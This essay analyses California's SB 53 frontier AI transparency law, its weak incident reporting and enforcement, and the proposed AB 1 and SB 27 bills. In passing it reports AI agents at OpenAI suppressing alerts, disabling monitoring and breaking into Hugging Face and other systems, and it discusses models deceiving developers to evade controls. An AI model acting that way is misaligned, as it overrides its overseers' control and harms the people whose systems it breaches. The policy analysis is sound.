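If D is 10, waiting costs 4 and is clearly the better choice. If D is 50, waiting costs 12, and the government should have restricted at once. The two options cost the same when D is 40.

People who agree about the probability and the stakes can therefore still disagree about disclosure, because they expect the damage to arrive at different speeds. SB 53 should appeal to someone who thinks AI will spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but should seem inadequate to someone who expects AI to start improving itself within the year. The calculation also assumes that a year of disclosure settles the question, which is optimistic for any law.

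### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale only the richest companies have reached. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large developers and have extra duties. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This leaves out deepfakes, job losses and most ordinary fraud.

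The main duties are as follows:

| What the developer must provide | Who must provide it | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | Large developers | Everyone | Reviewed yearly, with changes published within 30 days |
| A transparency report on each new frontier model | All covered developers | Everyone | By the time of release |
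| A summary of the risks from using models inside the company | Large developers | The state | Every three months |
| A report of a critical safety incident | All covered developers | The state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |

Large developers' transparency reports must also summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved in them (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A company can include all this in its system card, and may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published. The confidential reports go to the Office of Emergency Services.

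SB 53 also forbids companies from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes this as a duty to refrain from lying. A company that knowingly exaggerated a catastrophic risk to impress investors could in principle break the law, because the wording isn't limited to false reassurance, though people usually discuss the rule as a ban on hiding danger.

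The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and far less for the leading developers. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue. Several violations could add up, but the fines alone are unlikely to deter these companies.

### The first year

It is hard to say how much the law added to what companies already published. Twelve leading AI companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). Since January, the largest developers can no longer quietly stop publishing frameworks, and the state can take them to court for breaking their own published promises, which is a real but modest gain.

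The law's worst failure was in incident reporting. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so neither provision applied. The only other category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it excludes tests meant to provoke such deception.

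Lawyers could disagree about whether OpenAI's models met that description. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the threshold, and that as a result much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports. The main evidence about the most alarming AI behaviour of 2026 would therefore probably have come out in the same way without SB 53.

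Requiring death or injury was a mistake for a law whose purpose is to generate evidence. A break-in that hurts nobody can reveal the same weakness as one that kills, and the state would much rather learn of the weakness from the harmless one. But a lower threshold is hard to write. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, June 2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, draws a comparison with the law Congress passed in 2022 on reporting critical cyber incidents. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that law covers.

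Californians can't yet see what the confidential reports contain. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The summaries must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If the first one reports no incidents for a year in which agents from several companies broke into other people's systems, that will be fairly strong evidence that the reporting threshold is too high.

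Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that it has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement depends on news reports, tips from insiders and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough". An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

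Tips from insiders were supposed to make up for some of this, but late amendments narrowed the whistleblower protections, as Winshell (2025) described in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final law's special protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, would probably not have qualified. It is odd to protect only the safety team, since an engineer who stumbles on a hidden problem may know more about it than they do.

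*Trust but Verify* is more favourable to SB 53, calling it a "critical first step". It also says that California needs to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that improves itself. Those are large gaps in a law meant to supply evidence. The review's support for the law is not surprising, because Singer, one of its writers, was also a lead writer of the report whose transparency recommendations went into SB 53. (Another of the review's writers has since moved to Anthropic and a third to the Office of Emergency Services.) That support makes the review's admission about incident reporting more convincing.

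California has also acted through the courts. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. He accused the company of being a public nuisance and of making deceptive promises about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to order changes and take away the profits from what he calls risky practices. His complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

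Supporters of disclosure can fairly count this as a success, since OpenAI published evidence and a public official used it. But the suit, like the European investigations, gives companies a reason to publish less. OpenAI also replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. SB 53 would ease both problems if it required every developer to report such incidents, because then no company could avoid attention by keeping quiet.

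### Falling transparency, and tests that others can repeat

SB 53 applies to a handful of companies and one kind of risk. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more, and its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new questions and companies added to the index. If ten companies average 58 and three newcomers score 15 each, the average drops to 48 although none of the ten has changed. But Vishwarupe and colleagues note that six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for basic information about their models.

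They also note that no major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model that has seen the questions can do well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. This would exaggerate the risk in a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it in a test of good behaviour.

Vishwarupe and colleagues, who work at Oxford, think scientists should deal with some of this themselves. They argue that AI safety has the usual relationship between importance and evidence backwards. Anyone can repeat a routine test of image recognition, but a company's statement that its model gives no meaningful help with weapons may rest on a paragraph of prose. They want NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, to require any paper making such a claim to list it, state its limits and identify the material needed to check it. How much the paper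 could then conclude would depend on who had been able to see that material:

- If publication would be safe, researchers would release the prompts, code, scoring rules and exact version of the model, so that anyone could rerun the test.
- If publication would be risky but confidential review is possible, a panel or approved auditors would examine the material. The paper could make a strong but qualified claim.
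- If the material is too dangerous even for confidential review, the paper could mention the result as background, but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

The last rule is the most useful part of the proposal. Companies often have good reasons to withhold the results of tests involving pathogens, but those reasons don't make the results more reliable. The rule would apply equally to claims that a model has crossed a danger threshold and claims that it hasn't.

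NeurIPS cannot control what a company publishes on its own website, where most of these claims appear. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that system cards rely on research from the conference, and that other conferences copied its earlier rules on reproducibility. That is reasonable, but a company with a weak test could choose not to submit it. A repeatable test can also be a bad one, since a model that recognises the test may produce the same misleading result in a second laboratory.

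The release of Claude Mythos Preview shows that even a fairly open company falls far short of this standard. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI ran its own tests. But Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment and that outsiders still couldn't reproduce the safety claims. Confidential review would suit this case well, since the hazardous details concern unfixed flaws that a panel of security experts could examine.

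### The case against relying on disclosure

SB 53 holds large developers to their own safety frameworks, which record what they intend to do. A company that promises monthly tests may break the law by skipping one, a risk it could mostly avoid by promising to test "as appropriate". Unless someone sets a minimum standard, careful lawyers will recommend the vaguer promise. KQED reported in July that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had warned that many of them were quietly retreating from their commitments, as one would expect if firm promises are a liability.

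Companies also choose what to disclose, and Moses argues that their risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information. "Consistently" may be too strong, given that Anthropic published a correction that made its model look worse. But outsiders can't estimate how much is missing, and a company may not know either. OpenAI could hardly have reported the Hugging Face break-in before it realised that its own models were responsible.

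Disclosure could also become an excuse for doing nothing else. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that if governments demand too much evidence before they act, they will systematically neglect some risks. They note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. In the earlier example, waiting one year could be well worthwhile, but waiting five years, with a request for one more study at the end of each, could easily be worse than restricting at the start.

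This is a good argument against treating SB 53 as final, but not against the law itself. Casper and colleagues themselves say that regulation should first aim to help people find and study AI risks. Legislators could also prevent endless delay by specifying in the law which findings would trigger stricter rules. If they had done that in 2025, they would have had to decide in advance what should happen when an agent attacked a real company.

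### Why start with disclosure

Disclosure's main advantage is that it is useful whether or not the dangers are real. If they are, people get earlier warning, and if not, sceptics get the evidence to show it. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with members of the AI Futures Project about almost everything to do with the speed of AI, but in their joint essay they agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial, which they could say of few other policies.

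A hard limit is much riskier, because its value depends on the forecast behind it. Suppose legislators in 2019 had believed the most worried reading of OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement and required a government licence for any language model that large. The flood of propaganda they feared didn't come after the model's release, so the rule would have prevented little. It would also have covered models small enough to run on a phone, and many universities and start-ups would have stayed out of the field. Legislators could have repealed the rule later, but the licensed companies would have had a strong interest in keeping it.

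Thresholds also go out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years (10²⁶ / 9), well below SB 53's line. Disclosure laws have this problem too, but the consequences are milder, because a company wrongly covered by SB 53 has to write some reports, while a ban would make it stop work.

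The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly defends mandatory transparency on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws. The pace of change is a persuasive argument against fixed limits on what a model may do, but a much less persuasive one against outside testing, which does not require anyone to predict how AI will develop and produces the evidence that voluntary reports leave out.

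### The turn towards restriction

The incidents of summer 2026 changed Newsom's position. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to prepare stronger safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also told them to speed up two new laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a class of government-approved auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. As Moses notes, neither law requires developers to be audited.

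The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing at every stage from training to use, and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would also have the power to cap recursive self-improvement. The recommendations go further than SB 1047 in some respects.

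OpenAI had by then asked California to strengthen SB 53 as well, citing its own July incident, according to the blogger Goryachev. Amodei had called in September for the industry to pace its work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he said the law should include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

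How much that wait would slow a company down depends on how fast it was already moving. If it would otherwise produce a much stronger model every 300 days, an extra 75 days each time cuts its pace by 20% (75 / 375). If AI has shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait cuts the pace by 71% (75 / 105). The rule would therefore cost little if self-improvement turns out to be slow, and would have most effect in the situation that people fear. This is a real advantage over a fixed limit, because nobody has to know in advance which forecast is correct. (The true slowdown would be smaller, since staff could keep working with older models in the meantime.)

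Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, and each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

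The Institute for Security and Technology, reviewing a federal framework in June, pointed out that the effectiveness of a power to evaluate or block models depends on the agency that holds it. Under the framework, government evaluators would have to test each model before release, but they couldn't stop the release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. If the agency were understaffed, the public would think models had been properly checked for safety when they hadn't.

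### AB 1 and SB 27

California's two main bills appeared on 7 December 2026. AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would fix many of the faults in SB 53. It would extend incident reporting to cases like those of the summer and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. It would also strengthen whistleblower protections and require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. That matters because the Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model.

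The most important change would have the state assign evaluators to work inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. This would supply the verification promised under "trust but verify." The US nuclear regulator already stations its own inspectors at power plants. On-site evaluators could ask for a log the day something goes wrong, rather than wait weeks for the company to publish an account. They might come to see problems from the company's side or hope for a job there, but rotating them between companies would help.

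AB 1 would also let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). This makes it partly a restriction, but one that depends on evidence about a particular model rather than a general forecast. In *RTFB*, a close reading of both bills, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who is very worried about AI, says AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. The record of the first year supports him on incident reporting and verification.

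SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, goes much further. Developers would publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power among safety work, research and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check them. The Office of Emergency Services could then limit the computing power used for research, set a minimum for safety work, and delay the use of new models in AI research.

The monthly figures would be valuable even without the limits, because they would replace some of the guesses behind forecasts of self-improving AI with data.

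Limits on the share of computing power a company can use for research are harder to defend. Suppose a company uses 60% of its million chips for research and the state caps research at 40%. The company must cut its research from 600,000 chips to 400,000, but once it buys another 500,000 chips, it can use 600,000 for research again, so the cap has only delayed it. A proportional cap also treats companies unequally. A company with many paying customers needs most of its chips to serve them and may never reach the limit, while a new laboratory with few customers would reach it immediately. Mowshowitz notes that SB 27 could also lead to absolute limits, which would avoid the first problem but would require the state to decide how much progress to allow.

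Mowshowitz supports SB 27 anyway. He writes that a year ago he would not have endorsed such a bill, because he would have worried that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively, but that self-improvement may now be less than a year away. He has, in effect, raised his estimate of D in the earlier example. People who don't share that estimate have good reason to support AB 1 and reject SB 27.

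### Who would gain?

David Sacks, the presidential adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the rules it wants at the public's expense. Mowshowitz replies that the California bills meaningfully restrict only the leading developers, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage.

He is right about small companies, which the bills mostly leave alone. But new rules may be hardest on companies just large enough to fall under them. An evaluation programme costing $20 million a year would take 20% of a $100 million research budget but only 0.2% of a $10 billion one, so a rule can cost the leading companies money and still protect them from the next competitor. The state could reduce this effect by paying for the evaluators and charging each developer in proportion to its spending.

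Mowshowitz lists several OpenAI employees who welcomed the bills, though one had doubts about proportional computing caps. Their support doesn't settle the matter either way, because they were giving their own views. SB 53 lost its audit requirement when the legislature amended it, and OpenAI's lobbyists may take a different position from these employees when the new bills reach that stage.

### What can become law in time

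California's new session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The attorney general is a sponsor of AB 1 and SB 27, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

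Federal law could still override California's disclosure law and the proposals to go further. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek. Nobody has formally introduced it, and bills from the current Congress will not carry over to the new one on 3 January. The Justice Department also has a task force that challenges state AI laws, and its targets include California's.

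Timing may be a bigger obstacle. California bills normally take effect in the January after they pass, so these would take effect in January 2028. Thomas Woodside, whose organisation Secure AI Project co-sponsors both bills, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. To act sooner, the state would need a two-thirds vote in the legislature for an urgency clause, or would have to use the budget or the governor's emergency powers. An urgency clause would be easier to justify for AB 1's reporting rules, which companies could follow within weeks, than for computing limits that nobody has yet tried to set.
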